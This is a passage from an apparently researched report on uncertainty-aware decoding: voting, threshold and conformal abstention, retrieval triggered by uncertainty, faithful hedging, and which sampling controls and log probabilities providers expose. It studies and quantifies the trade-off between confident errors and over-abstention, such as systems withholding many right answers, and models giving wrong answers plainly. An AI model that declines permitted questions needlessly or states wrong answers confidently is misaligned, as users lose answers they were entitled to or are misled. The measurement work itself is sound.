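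NeuralConf, the researchers' own method, is a small neural network that reads a trace's sequence of token confidences and predicts whether the trace is right. They trained it on labelled traces from 600 questions per dataset. It separated right from wrong traces better than tail confidence did, but it helped the vote get only one or two more questions right. Most votes are not close, so even a much better score for individual traces rarely changes the winner.

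Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, had GPT-OSS-120B operate websites. At each step the system sampled several possible actions, such as clicking a link, and selected one to carry out. On the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, the model completed 38.8% with one sample per step and 43.2% with a vote among ten. The best of three DeepConf versions completed 43.8% with ten samples, about one task more than voting, and the other two completed 42.4% and 40.6%. DeepConf's most favourable result was on GoBrowse, a set of easier tasks, where it reached 90.3% with 20 samples and voting reached 87.8%.

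On a third set, Online-Mind2Web, voting lowered the success rate from 22.6% with one sample to 17.9% with ten and 15.1% with twenty. Lee and colleagues suspect that differently worded versions of the same action split the vote, although their system tries to merge them first. With ten samples, the DeepConf versions reached between 18.3% and 20.0%, still below the rate for a single sample.

Disagreement among the votes was a more useful signal. Lee and colleagues added a second call to the model, which compares the proposed actions and picks one. With five samples, making this call at every step raised success on WebArena-Lite only from 42.4% to 42.8%. Making it only when the two leading actions had similar numbers of votes raised success to 47.9% and used 12% fewer tokens than voting. The 47.9% is for the threshold that did best on the same tasks, and the average over all the thresholds they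 tried was 45.6%. Making the call at every step did worse partly because the second call sometimes overruled a nearly unanimous vote. The agent succeeded on 35.0% of the tasks where this happened and 46.9% of the rest, though the tasks where it happened may also have been harder.

*Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) tested the smallest model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, on GSM8K problems with eight traces each. A plain vote was right on 31.6% of the problems at a temperature of 1 and 41.3% at 0.6. The best of 30 DeepConf versions reached 33.4%. The paper does not state the temperature for DeepConf, which might also have done better at 0.6. No version with filtering exceeded 26.6%, which is unsurprising because keeping 10% of eight traces leaves only one trace to vote.

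Li and colleagues gained more by using probabilities to decide which traces to generate. Their method writes a greedy answer first, then returns to the most probable alternative it has not yet tried and continues greedily from there, so it never writes the same text twice. With eight traces, it reached about 44% on GSM8K. Weighting the votes by each trace's probability lowered accuracy from 44.1% to 41.8% for the small model and raised it from 88.9% to 89.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters. With the larger model, the method was no longer clearly better than ordinary voting at eight traces.

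### The errors that remain after a vote

Higher accuracy means fewer confident errors if the system words all its answers in the same way. But accuracy does not show how certain the model is about the answers it still gets wrong, and voting changes that too. It mostly corrects errors on which the traces disagree. Suppose a model answers 100 questions of three kinds:

| Questions | How the traces divide | Expected errors, one trace | Errors after a vote |
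|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90% right | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 40% right, the rest scattered | 6 | 0 |
| 10 | 10% right, 90% make the same mistake | 9 | 10 |

Voting reduces the number of errors from 23 to 10. However, few other traces shared 14 of the original 23 wrong answers, so a system that checked for agreement could have withheld them. After the vote, all ten wrong answers have 90% agreement, the same as the right answers in the first row, so no agreement threshold can separate them. Voting and abstention remove many of the same errors, so using both gains less than the sum of their separate benefits.

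Confidence filtering may make the remaining errors even harder to detect, because the wrong answers that pass the filter come from traces with high token confidence. With early stopping, a widely shared mistake can also reach 95% of the vote quickly, so the system may stop sampling sooner on a question it gets wrong than on a difficult one it gets right. Fu and colleagues name high confidence in incorrect reasoning as a key limitation, but their accuracy figures do not show how common it is among the remaining errors. Plotting the error rate against coverage after the vote would show how many of those errors a threshold could catch.

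## Experiments that withhold an answer or look it up when uncertainty is high

When uncertainty is high, a system can decline to answer, search for evidence, or give its answer with a warning. Without these options, it can remove a wrong answer only by finding a better one.

### Answering only above a threshold

In threshold abstention, the system generates an answer, computes a confidence score, and shows the answer only if the score reaches a set value. Suppose a calibrated model answers 100 questions, 20 at each of five confidence levels: 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.40. It gets 71 right and 29 wrong. Raising the threshold has these effects:

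| Threshold | Answers shown | Right | Wrong | Error rate | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 71 | 29 | 29% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 63 | 17 | 21% | 8 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 51 | 9 | 15% | 20 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 36 | 4 | 10% | 35 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 19 | 1 | 5% | 52 |

As the confidence threshold rises, each further error removed takes more right answers with it. A threshold of 0.5 removes 12 errors and 8 right answers, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 removes 3 more errors and 17 more right answers. In a calibrated model, withholding answers with a confidence of $c$ removes $c/(1-c)$ right answers per error, the same ratio as the penalty in the scoring rule for when to answer. *I-CALM* (2026), which encourages abstention through the prompt, treats lower coverage as a drawback only where right answers are also withheld.

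In an early test of this rule, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, measured how many questions Google's PaLM model could answer while keeping at least 80% of its answers right. They compared the probability of the answer, the share of ten samples that exactly matched the greedy answer, and a self-check in which the model judged its own answer:

| Questions | Accuracy when answering all | Coverage: agreement | Coverage: probability | Coverage: self-check |
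|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.5% | 88.1% | 87.6% | 81.8% |
| Natural Questions, unambiguous | 51.7% | 45.4% | 44.2% | 9.0% |
| AmbigQA, ambiguous | 44.8% | 26.2% | 17.4% | not tested |

For every 100 unambiguous questions from Natural Questions, the agreement threshold removed about 39 of the 48 wrong answers and about 15 of the 52 right ones. On ambiguous questions, such as where "the new fallout game" takes place, the model first stated an interpretation and then answered. Probability did worse than agreement on these questions, partly because it also depends on the interpretation's length. The gap was larger with a post-trained version of PaLM, where coverage was 52.9% for agreement and 27.3% for probability.

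In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) found that a post-trained Llama 2 model's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 84.4% to 86.0% when it declined to answer the 5% of questions with the highest semantic entropy. Declining 25% raised accuracy to 92.6%. Per 100 questions, this removed about 10 of the 16 wrong answers, but also 15 right ones. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, all their uncertainty signals were close to chance at identifying wrong answers, so using a threshold would have achieved little more than declining at random.

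### Thresholds compared with training to abstain

Developers can also train a model to say "I don't know" without using a threshold. Comparing such a model with a system that uses one is difficult, because whichever declines more questions will usually make fewer errors. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) solved this by setting each threshold so that both systems answered the same share of questions.

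They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions, without supporting documents. The strongest abstention training they tested, TruthRL, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Their own method trains the model only to answer correctly, then adds a threshold on the output of a probe that reads its hidden states. These are the error rates among the answers given:

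| Model and questions | Share answered | TruthRL | Original model, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 90.1% | 10.8% | 13.5% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PopQA | 43.4% | 27.9% | 37.7% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, TriviaQA | 78.1% | 15.4% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, PopQA | 20.1% | 31.5% | 28.5% | 25.0% |
| Average over all nine combinations | 55.8% | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |

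The remaining error rates are high. On PopQA, Qwen3 declined four out of five questions, yet with the three methods in the table, about 25% to 31% of the answers it gave were wrong.

At a fixed coverage $c$, a method can lower the error rate by correcting answers or by choosing better which ones to withhold. Zhang and colleagues separate the two:

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

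Here $r_0$ is the error rate when the original model answers everything. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of corrected answers divided by the number of questions answered, and $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and the trained model declines 30 questions, including 24 of those 40. If its other answers are unchanged, the trained model is wrong on 16 of the 70 questions it answers, or 23%. If training also corrects a net seven answers, the error rate falls to 9 of 70, or 13%.

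In these experiments, the original model would have got 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined wrong. The figure was 84.6% for a semantic entropy threshold on the original model and 59.5% for a log-probability threshold. TruthRL was therefore no better at recognizing errors than the semantic entropy threshold, and its advantage came from answering more questions correctly. A figure of 84% is less impressive on questions the model mostly gets wrong, because declining at random would also withhold mostly errors.

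The accuracy-trained model with a probe had an error rate 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, averaged across three versions of TruthRL. All of that advantage came from Qwen3, where the error rate was 5 points lower. The other two models did slightly worse than TruthRL. The probe's more dependable benefit is that an operator can adjust coverage at any time by moving a threshold. Retraining TruthRL with the reward for abstaining raised from −0.5 to 0.5 changed its coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine cases.

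Training for accuracy raised it by 2.4 to 5.9 points but often weakened Llama's own uncertainty signals. The probe was less affected because the researchers refitted it to the trained model. In a similar test with Qwen3-14B, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reports that a separate selector let the model answer more TriviaQA questions with fewer errors than an earlier filter did, but the paper does not show that the selector abstains reliably across datasets.

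### Setting the threshold in advance

Researchers can find the threshold that gives 80% accuracy after they have graded the test. A deployed system has to choose one beforehand. Conformal abstention, which Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, does this with a calibration set of $n$ questions whose answers are known. The model answers each one and gets a confidence score. For every possible threshold $\lambda$, let $W(\lambda)$ be the number of calibration questions on which the system would show a wrong answer. The method picks the lowest threshold for which

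$$\frac{W(\lambda) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable rate of wrong answers. With 199 calibration questions and a limit of 10%, the system may show at most 19 wrong answers in calibration. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next answer is wrong. With a limit of 5%, no threshold can satisfy the rule unless there are at least 19 calibration questions, so in the experiments with 10 or 15 the system declined everything.

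The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new question could equally well have been any of the calibration questions. If this holds, the chance of showing a wrong answer to the new question is at most $\alpha$, whichever model and confidence score are used.

This guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, and an unlucky set can give too low a threshold. A stronger version keeps the wrong-answer rate within the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%, over the choice of calibration set. The simplest way is to subtract a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ from the limit, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure and $n$ is the number of calibration questions. With 800 questions and a $\delta$ of 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so a limit of 10% requires a rate of at most 5.7% in calibration. Tighter formulas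 allow a smaller margin.

The limit also applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. Declining half the questions at random would halve this number without making the remaining answers any more reliable. The difference is large in the results for Gemini Pro, the Google model that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested. One of their scores asks the model how many of ten extra samples match its greedy answer. They used 800 calibration questions from TriviaQA and 3,200 from Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when someone could have visited a place:

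| Questions and limit | Score | Declined | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 20% | Matching samples | 11.5% | 14.2% | 16% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Matching samples | 65.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Log probability | 54.4% | 6.2% | 14% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Matching samples | 33.1% | 3.5% | 5% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Log probability | 61.4% | 3.8% | 10% |

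The method met every limit. But on TriviaQA, the stricter limit for matching samples made the system decline more than five times as many questions, and the answers it still gave were no more accurate. The apparent rise from 16% to 20% could be chance, since the test had only 200 questions. With a simpler score that counts matches one at a time, the system met the 10% limit only by declining every question, apparently because even the answers on which all ten samples agreed contained too many errors. Agreement worked much better on Temporal Sequences, where answers are often long and log probability is a poor guide.

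### Limiting errors among the answers shown

Users see only the answers that pass the threshold, so a limit on the error rate among those answers is more useful. But it is harder to guarantee, because this rate can rise or fall as the threshold increases.

*COIN* (2025) and *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) both set a threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted answers below a chosen limit with high probability. The 2026 method computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each threshold, using the calibration answers that pass it, then picks the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the limit. If 100 calibration answers pass and five are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but the 95% upper bound is about 10%. Guaranteeing a 5% limit would take at least 59 passing answers, even if none were wrong.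 If more than 5% of a model's most confident answers are wrong, no threshold on its confidence score can keep the error rate below 5%.

A less conservative method keeps a running total over the answers shown. For an error limit of $\alpha$, each right answer subtracts $\alpha$, each wrong one adds $1-\alpha$, and the total must not exceed zero. At a 10% limit, nine right answers offset one wrong one. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an exact counterexample in which a threshold chosen this way breaks the limit. The total can rise or fall as the threshold changes, which can make the choice unstable, so the paper adds a correction.

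### When the guarantee fails

If new questions differ from the calibration questions, they are no longer exchangeable and the guarantee does not apply. Suppose 80% of the calibration questions are about well-known topics and 20% about obscure ones. At the chosen threshold, the system gives wrong answers to 4% of the well-known questions and 24% of the obscure ones. The overall rate is

$$0.8 \times 4\% + 0.2 \times 24\% = 8\%,$$

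within a limit of 10%. If obscure topics later make up 70% of the questions, the rate rises to 18%, although the model and the threshold are unchanged. Even before the shift, anyone who asked only about obscure topics got wrong answers 24% of the time. Updating the model or changing the prompt can break the guarantee in the same way, so the operator would need to calibrate again.

The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the labels. For Temporal Sequences, the researchers used another prompt to Gemini to judge whether an answer matched the reference, and they found four mistakes in the 100 cases they checked by hand. They calculate that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than measured, so the 3.5% in the table could be as high as 8.5%.

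Questions with no correct answer cause a different problem, because their confidence scores overlap with those for questions the model gets wrong (*Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, 2026). In that paper's tests, a confidence threshold strict enough to cap answers to unanswerable questions let through only 12% to 31% of the questions the model could answer correctly, and with a 14-billion-parameter model it failed to meet the cap at all. A score trained to detect unanswerable questions did not separate right answers from wrong ones either, so a system needs both scores. Tomani and colleagues similarly found that counting words such as "perhaps" detected about half of the unanswerable questions but was almost useless for finding wrong answers to ordinary ones, with an average AUROC of 0.53.

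### Removing uncertain claims from a long answer

A system can split an answer into claims, compute a confidence score for each, and delete those below a threshold. The scores could come from the claim-by-claim version of semantic entropy from Farquhar and colleagues. This approach can keep much of the correct text that would be lost if the system declined to write a whole biography because one date was doubtful.

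The conformal method extends to this case. For each calibration answer, the developer records the highest confidence score among its false claims, or zero if it has none. To limit the share of answers containing a false claim to 10% with 99 calibration answers, the developer sets the threshold at the 90th of these values in ascending order. The system then keeps only claims that score above the threshold. A new answer filtered this way contains a false claim at most 10% of the time on average, provided it is exchangeable with the calibration answers.

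Suppose a biography has eight true claims, with confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.78, 0.70 and 0.60, and two false ones at 0.75 and 0.40. A threshold of 0.80 removes both false claims and three true ones. At a threshold of 0.95, only two true claims remain. A threshold that high is likely whenever the model assigns high confidence to false claims. If ten of the 99 calibration answers contain a false claim with a confidence above 0.95, the threshold has to exceed 0.95 for every future answer.

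Long answers make this limit harder to meet, because one false claim counts as a failure even if the rest are true. If each remaining claim independently has a 98% chance of being true, the chance that every claim is true is 82% for ten claims and 55% for thirty. Limiting the average share of false claims instead would let the system keep more text. Deleting a claim can also leave a later sentence that makes no sense without it, such as one that begins "Two years later", so the system may need to rewrite what remains.

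### Looking the answer up

Searching for information can correct an error, while withholding an answer when uncertainty passes a threshold can only hide it. Always searching takes time and can bring in misleading documents, so several systems search only when the model is uncertain.

FLARE, which Zhengbao Jiang and other researchers introduced in 2023, decides sentence by sentence whether to look something up. The model drafts the next sentence, and the system keeps it if every token has a probability above a threshold. Otherwise, the system uses the draft as a search query, and the model rewrites the sentence using the results. If the draft is "She was born in Vienna in 1902" and the year has a low probability, the query can leave out the year so that a wrong guess doesn't distort the search.

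Das and Roy (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, make the decision before the model writes its first token. Their small control module reads the token entropy, the gap between the two most probable tokens and the model's hidden state. It also reads short descriptions of the available documents, so it can skip a search that is unlikely to help. These are their results for Mistral 7B on PopQA, compared with a system that always searches and two that generate extra text or run an extra check to control the search:

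| System | F1 (word overlap with the reference) | Hallucination rate | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always search | 42.5 | 18.4% | 450 ms |
| Self-RAG | 58.4 | 9.1% | 820 ms |
| CRAG | 61.2 | 7.5% | 950 ms |
| Control module | 63.8 | 6.2% | 291 ms |

The comparison includes no system that never searches, so we can't tell how much the searches helped. On questions that require combining several facts, the module obtained the necessary context 68% of the time, compared with 88% for a system that always searches. The paper also contains inconsistencies that lower confidence in its figures. For example, its text attributes a gain of over 17 points on these questions to the document descriptions, but its results show a gain of 7.

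The most important limitation, which Das and Roy report themselves, is that the entropy of right and wrong answers overlapped, although wrong answers generally had higher entropy. When the model has firmly learned a common misconception, entropy is low and the module skips the search, as it does for a fact the model knows. The module is therefore least likely to search for outside evidence on the errors that most need it. Das and Roy do not report how often this happened.

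*Beyond the Context Window* (Olufadewa, Adesina et al., 2026) describes a system that uses entropy later in the process. A classifier first sends questions about a whole document straight to an expensive model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reads the complete documents. For all other questions, the system retrieves excerpts and starts to answer from them. If the average entropy of the first 30 tokens exceeds 1.2, it discards the attempt and sends the question to Gemini too. On LongBench v2, a test with very long documents, the system answered 56.9% of questions correctly, compared with 41.2% using excerpts alone and 58.4% using complete documents. It used Gemini for only 18.2% of questions and cut token costs by 70.7%.

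If the system otherwise gives the same answers as the excerpt baseline, gaining 15.7 points by rerouting 18.2% of questions means that at least 86% of them went from wrong to right, which would require almost perfect routing. Complete documents gave the right answer only 58.4% of the time overall, so some other difference between the systems may have contributed to the gain.

In a separate set of 2,000 answers, 94% of those with an entropy below 0.6 agreed with their sources, while 72% of those above 1.8 were hallucinated. The other 6% of low-entropy answers would go unchecked, as would an answer that faithfully repeats a false document. The researchers also examined 100 high-entropy failures and traced 67 to a top-ranked excerpt that was on the right topic but factually contradictory.

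A model can also search before it abstains. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a language model grades other models' answers. When it is uncertain, it searches the web, and if it is still uncertain, it passes the case to a person. The method uses human labels to set the uncertainty thresholds so that, with high probability, the error rate among the verdicts the model gives stays below a chosen limit.

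### Matching the wording to the uncertainty

A system can also give an uncertain answer and word it as uncertain. In May 2026, Yona and colleagues proposed "faithful uncertainty", the idea that a model's wording should match how likely it is to contradict itself if asked again. The model would use "I am confident" when repeated samples agree and "I think, but I'm not sure" when they often conflict.

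Yona and colleagues argue that faithful hedging is more achievable than eliminating errors. A system would need to know which of its answers are true to avoid every error, but it only needs to measure its own consistency to hedge faithfully, which sampling can already do. The argument is sound, but the method is limited because a model that repeats a misconception in every sample would be faithful in stating it confidently. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge can fix.

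The same signal would also control tool use. The model would search when its own answers conflict, then weigh what it finds against its confidence in its original answer. Yona and colleagues want tests of such systems to penalize needless searches for facts already in the model's knowledge, as well as reliance on sources that contradict that knowledge, even if the final answer is right. Searching only when answers conflict would reduce the number of searches, but it would also miss low-entropy misconceptions, in which the model consistently gives the same wrong answer, as Das and Roy observed.

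Training a model to hedge in this way is difficult. A fixed set of training examples labels certain facts as uncertain, but the facts a model can state correctly change during training, so it can learn to hedge on answers it would get right. Overconfidence from post-training would carry over into the wording of the hedges. A model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions an obscure name, without using its own uncertainty. A useful hedge should also give the reason for the uncertainty, because an ambiguous question calls for a different reply from a question about a fact the model can't recall.

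The proposal doesn't include a trial of the complete system. It defines hallucinations as confident errors, so adding a hedge to a wrong answer reduces hallucinations by definition. Whether fewer people are misled depends on how readers treat the hedge. If every answer carries one, readers can't use it to decide which answers to check.

### What each response costs

Take the 100 questions from the beginning of this section again, with a threshold of 0.7. The model gives 40 answers below the threshold, half of them right. Suppose that a search would find the right answer to 80% of those 40 questions. For comparison, the table includes a system that always answers but corrects five of the original errors, a gain near the upper end of what accuracy training achieved in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues:

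| Response | Right answers shown | Wrong answers stated plainly | Wrong answers with a hedge | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 71 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer everything, five errors corrected | 76 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Decline below 0.7 | 51 | 9 | 0 | 40 |
| Hedge below 0.7 | 71 | 9 | 20 | 0 |
| Search below 0.7 | 83 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

Declining to answer leaves the fewest wrong answers, but it withholds one right answer for every error it removes. That trade is worthwhile for questions about drug doses but not for a pub quiz. Hedging keeps every right answer but adds a warning to 20 of them, and a reader who ignores the warnings still sees all 29 errors.

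Searching is the only one of these responses to uncertainty that increases the number of right answers, but its benefit depends on the assumption that searches find the right answer 80% of the time. If they found it only half the time, the system would do no better than answering from memory, and it would state the wrong answers just as plainly. The system can reduce that risk by checking its uncertainty again after the search and declining to answer if it is still high.

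Declining, hedging and searching all leave the nine wrong answers above the threshold unchanged. A system that searched on every question might correct some of them, but it would run 60 more searches, 51 of them for questions the model had already answered correctly.

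## What released models and serving software show

Most of the experiments described so far used open-weight models, whose decoder anyone can replace. But the leading commercial models run on their providers' computers, and developers reach them through an API, so they can use only the controls and signals that the provider offers.

### What providers let developers see and control

OpenAI's interface has long offered most of what a simple uncertainty-aware decoder needs. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a developer can set a temperature from 0 to 2 and a top-p threshold, bias the logits of chosen tokens, and request up to 128 answers at once. The service can also return log probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position, which is enough to compute the margin between the top two tokens but not the exact entropy. If the 20 tokens hold 98% of the probability in a vocabulary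 of 200,000, the missing 2% adds between 0.08 and 0.32 nats to the entropy.

However, the newest reasoning models mostly don't support these options. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, accepts no custom temperature or top-p value and returns no log probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). For the rest of the GPT-6 family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove these settings whenever reasoning is on. This implies that the settings still work on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which can run with reasoning off. A developer who wants token probabilities from these two models therefore has to turn reasoning off, which on hard problems probably loses more accuracy than a better decoder would add.

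Anthropic has removed the same controls from its newer Claude models. When it released Claude Opus 4.8, it told developers that custom values for temperature, top-p or top-k cause an error on that model and on Opus 4.7. The *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) give a similar warning for Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts custom values, although text generated with them may lack Anthropic's watermark. Anthropic's documentation for its programming tools describes top-p and top-k as unsupported on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, a reference that covers the current Claude Fable 5.2, does not list log probabilities as a request option or as part of a reply.

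Google's latest general-use Gemini models don't support temperature, top-k, top-p or a choice of how many answers to return, according to *モデル構成を使用してレスポンスを制御する*, Google's guide to model settings for its Firebase service. Some Gemini models ignore these settings instead of rejecting them, so a program may keep requesting a temperature of zero without any effect. An experiment that compared temperatures on such a model would find no difference because the model ignores the setting.

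Access to Gemini's log probabilities has been short-lived. Dong (2025) announced them for Google's Vertex AI platform in July 2025 in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*. In a later forum post, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reproduced an error message stating that the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro do not support them, and reported that the same request had worked until that day. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, another developer received none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash but still got them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google Cloud still lists log probabilities in its general description of requests, but a particular model may not return them.

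| Models | Temperature and truncation | Log probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, reasoning on | No | No |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, reasoning off | Apparently yes | Apparently yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Haiku 5.5 | Custom values can cause an error | None documented |
| Latest general-use Gemini models | No | Developers report none from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash |

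Developers using reasoning models lose more when they can't see the probabilities within the trace than when they can't see the final answer's probability, which is a weak signal once the model has written its trace.

### Which methods still work

Without log probabilities, developers can't measure token entropy, so they can't build AdaDec, EDEN, DeepConf or a contrastive decoder around these models. Search also requires resuming from a partial text. Some Claude models allow this through "prefill", where the developer supplies the beginning of the reply and the model continues it. Anthropic returns an error if a developer tries this on a model that doesn't support it, so a program outside the service can't go back to an uncertain point and try another continuation.

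Methods that compare complete answers need only text, so semantic confidence, discrete semantic entropy, majority voting, minimum Bayes risk decoding and conformal abstention based on agreement remain possible. A developer can also ask the model for a confidence percentage, but in Gabriel and Wang's tests this was a weaker signal than agreement.

The main drawback is cost. If each answer takes 2,000 tokens, including its reasoning, the output for ten answers costs $0.20 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $0.01 with GPT-6 Luna at the standard prices in OpenAI's changelog. With Claude Fable 5.2, it costs $0.80 at the price Anthropic announced in November 2026. Generating ten answers may be acceptable for a medical or legal question, but it multiplies the output bill of a busy chat service by ten.

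Hidden sampling settings also make agreement between sampled answers harder to interpret. Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital gives Canberra a probability of 0.60 at a temperature of 1. If the provider samples at 0.5 instead, Canberra appears in 81% of the answers, although the model has not changed. A system that requires 75% agreement would decline to answer at a temperature of 1 but answer at 0.5. A developer can allow for this by setting the threshold on labelled questions sent through the same service, but this works only until the provider changes the hidden settings.

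Providers may use uncertainty internally even where they hide it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes a "pro mode" that "applies more model work to a request before returning a single final answer". OpenAI recommends it for difficult tasks where reliability matters more than speed. The extra work could include sampling several answers and choosing among them, but OpenAI does not describe the procedure or mention uncertainty. Developers pay for the additional tokens but don't learn whether the model reached its answer consistently.

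### Samplers in open software

People who run open-weight models themselves have far more choice. In their 2025 versions, three widely used programs all included samplers that respond to the shape of the model's probabilities, but only one of them switched such a sampler on by default:

| Software | Uncertainty-based options | Default behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp, often used on personal computers | Min-p, top-nσ, typical sampling, entropy-based temperature | Min-p on at 0.05, the others off |
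| vLLM, used to serve many users at once | Min-p | Off, unless the model's own settings file turns it on |
| Hugging Face Transformers, a research library | Min-p, typical sampling, eta sampling | Off; greedy decoding unless the user or the model's settings file requests sampling |

Typical sampling keeps tokens whose surprisal is close to the entropy, and eta sampling lowers its probability cutoff when entropy is high. The entropy-based temperature in llama.cpp rises with uncertainty. Like min-p, all three methods are better suited to writing stories than to answering factual questions.

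The default settings in llama.cpp show why we can't infer much about errors from min-p being switched on. The program combined min-p at 0.05 with top-k at 40, top-p at 0.95 and a temperature of 0.8, which it applied last. In the earlier example, the model gives Canberra 0.80, Sydney 0.07, Melbourne 0.05, Perth 0.04 and Brisbane 0.03. Top-p removes Brisbane and everything below it. Min-p removes nothing more, because Perth has exactly 5% of Canberra's probability. After the temperature adjustment, Canberra's probability is 0.91, so the program would still name a wrong capital about 9% of the time, whereas greedy decoding would always name Canberra.

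It is also unclear how many people use these options. A program may include a sampler that few people select, and widespread use of a sampler may only mean that it is the default. Nguyen and colleagues removed their original figures for min-p's adoption after Schaeffer and colleagues found them unsubstantiated. Even reliable adoption figures wouldn't measure accuracy, since many people choose a sampler for the style of its prose.

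None of these samplers provides a way to abstain. A developer who wants abstention, semantic grouping or a search at uncertain steps has to add code around the program or inside it. Open software makes that possible because it gives access to the logits.

### Similar accuracy, very different error rates

Released models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. In September 2025, OpenAI compared its older o4-mini with a small GPT-5 reasoning model on SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions. The GPT-5 system card, published a month earlier, also gives results for a larger pair:

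| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |

A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead of the small GPT-5 model, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of scoring rewards guessing. With a penalty of one point per error, the small GPT-5 model would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini −51.

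The small GPT-5 model seems to have chosen fairly well which questions to decline. It answered 48% of the questions and got 22% of all questions right. If o4-mini had declined questions at random until it answered the same share, it would have got only about 12% right. But the small GPT-5 model was still far from reliable, since 54% of the answers it gave were wrong. The improvement was much smaller between the larger models. GPT-5 thinking made 6 fewer errors per 100 questions than o3, so the o4-mini comparison is not typical.

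The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis introduced a broader test, AA-Omniscience, in November 2025. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics and gives one point for a right answer, zero for declining and minus one for an error. Final scores are scaled to range from −100 to 100. In the original results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero, so most gave more wrong answers than right ones. All of these models are older than GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2, so the figures are not estimates of current error rates.

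The benchmark's questions are also much harder than ordinary requests, so a model that is wrong on 40% of SimpleQA questions will not be wrong in 40% of conversations. A model that searches the web may do much better than one that answers from memory.

### Separating decoding from everything else

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of decoding. The small GPT-5 model and o4-mini had different training, and OpenAI did not attribute the lower error rate to a new decoder. Training alone could make a model say "I don't know" more often, as TruthRL did. Two products may also differ in their hidden instructions, search tools and amount of reasoning. Nor does a high error rate show that a provider ignores uncertainty, since the provider may have set a low confidence threshold for answering to avoid annoying users with refusals.

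Testing the same model with and without a method is more informative, as Kalai and colleagues did with their check for agreement between two answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, the scores they report imply these rates:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Withheld if two answers disagree | 61% | 9% | 30% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors, but it also removed one right answer for every two errors it caught. It used no token probabilities, so a developer could apply it to a current model that does not expose them. The errors that remained (9%) are mostly ones the model made twice. These figures come from factual questions with short answers and may not hold for long reports or tasks with many steps.

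No field trial of uncertainty-aware decoding with real users appears to have been published. In the human studies described earlier, participants rated stories or experts rated a small number of answers, but the studies did not follow people who relied on the answers. A field trial would randomly assign users to the same model with the method on or off. Researchers would need to count the wrong answers users accepted, the right answers the system withheld, and the times users rephrased a question until the system answered.

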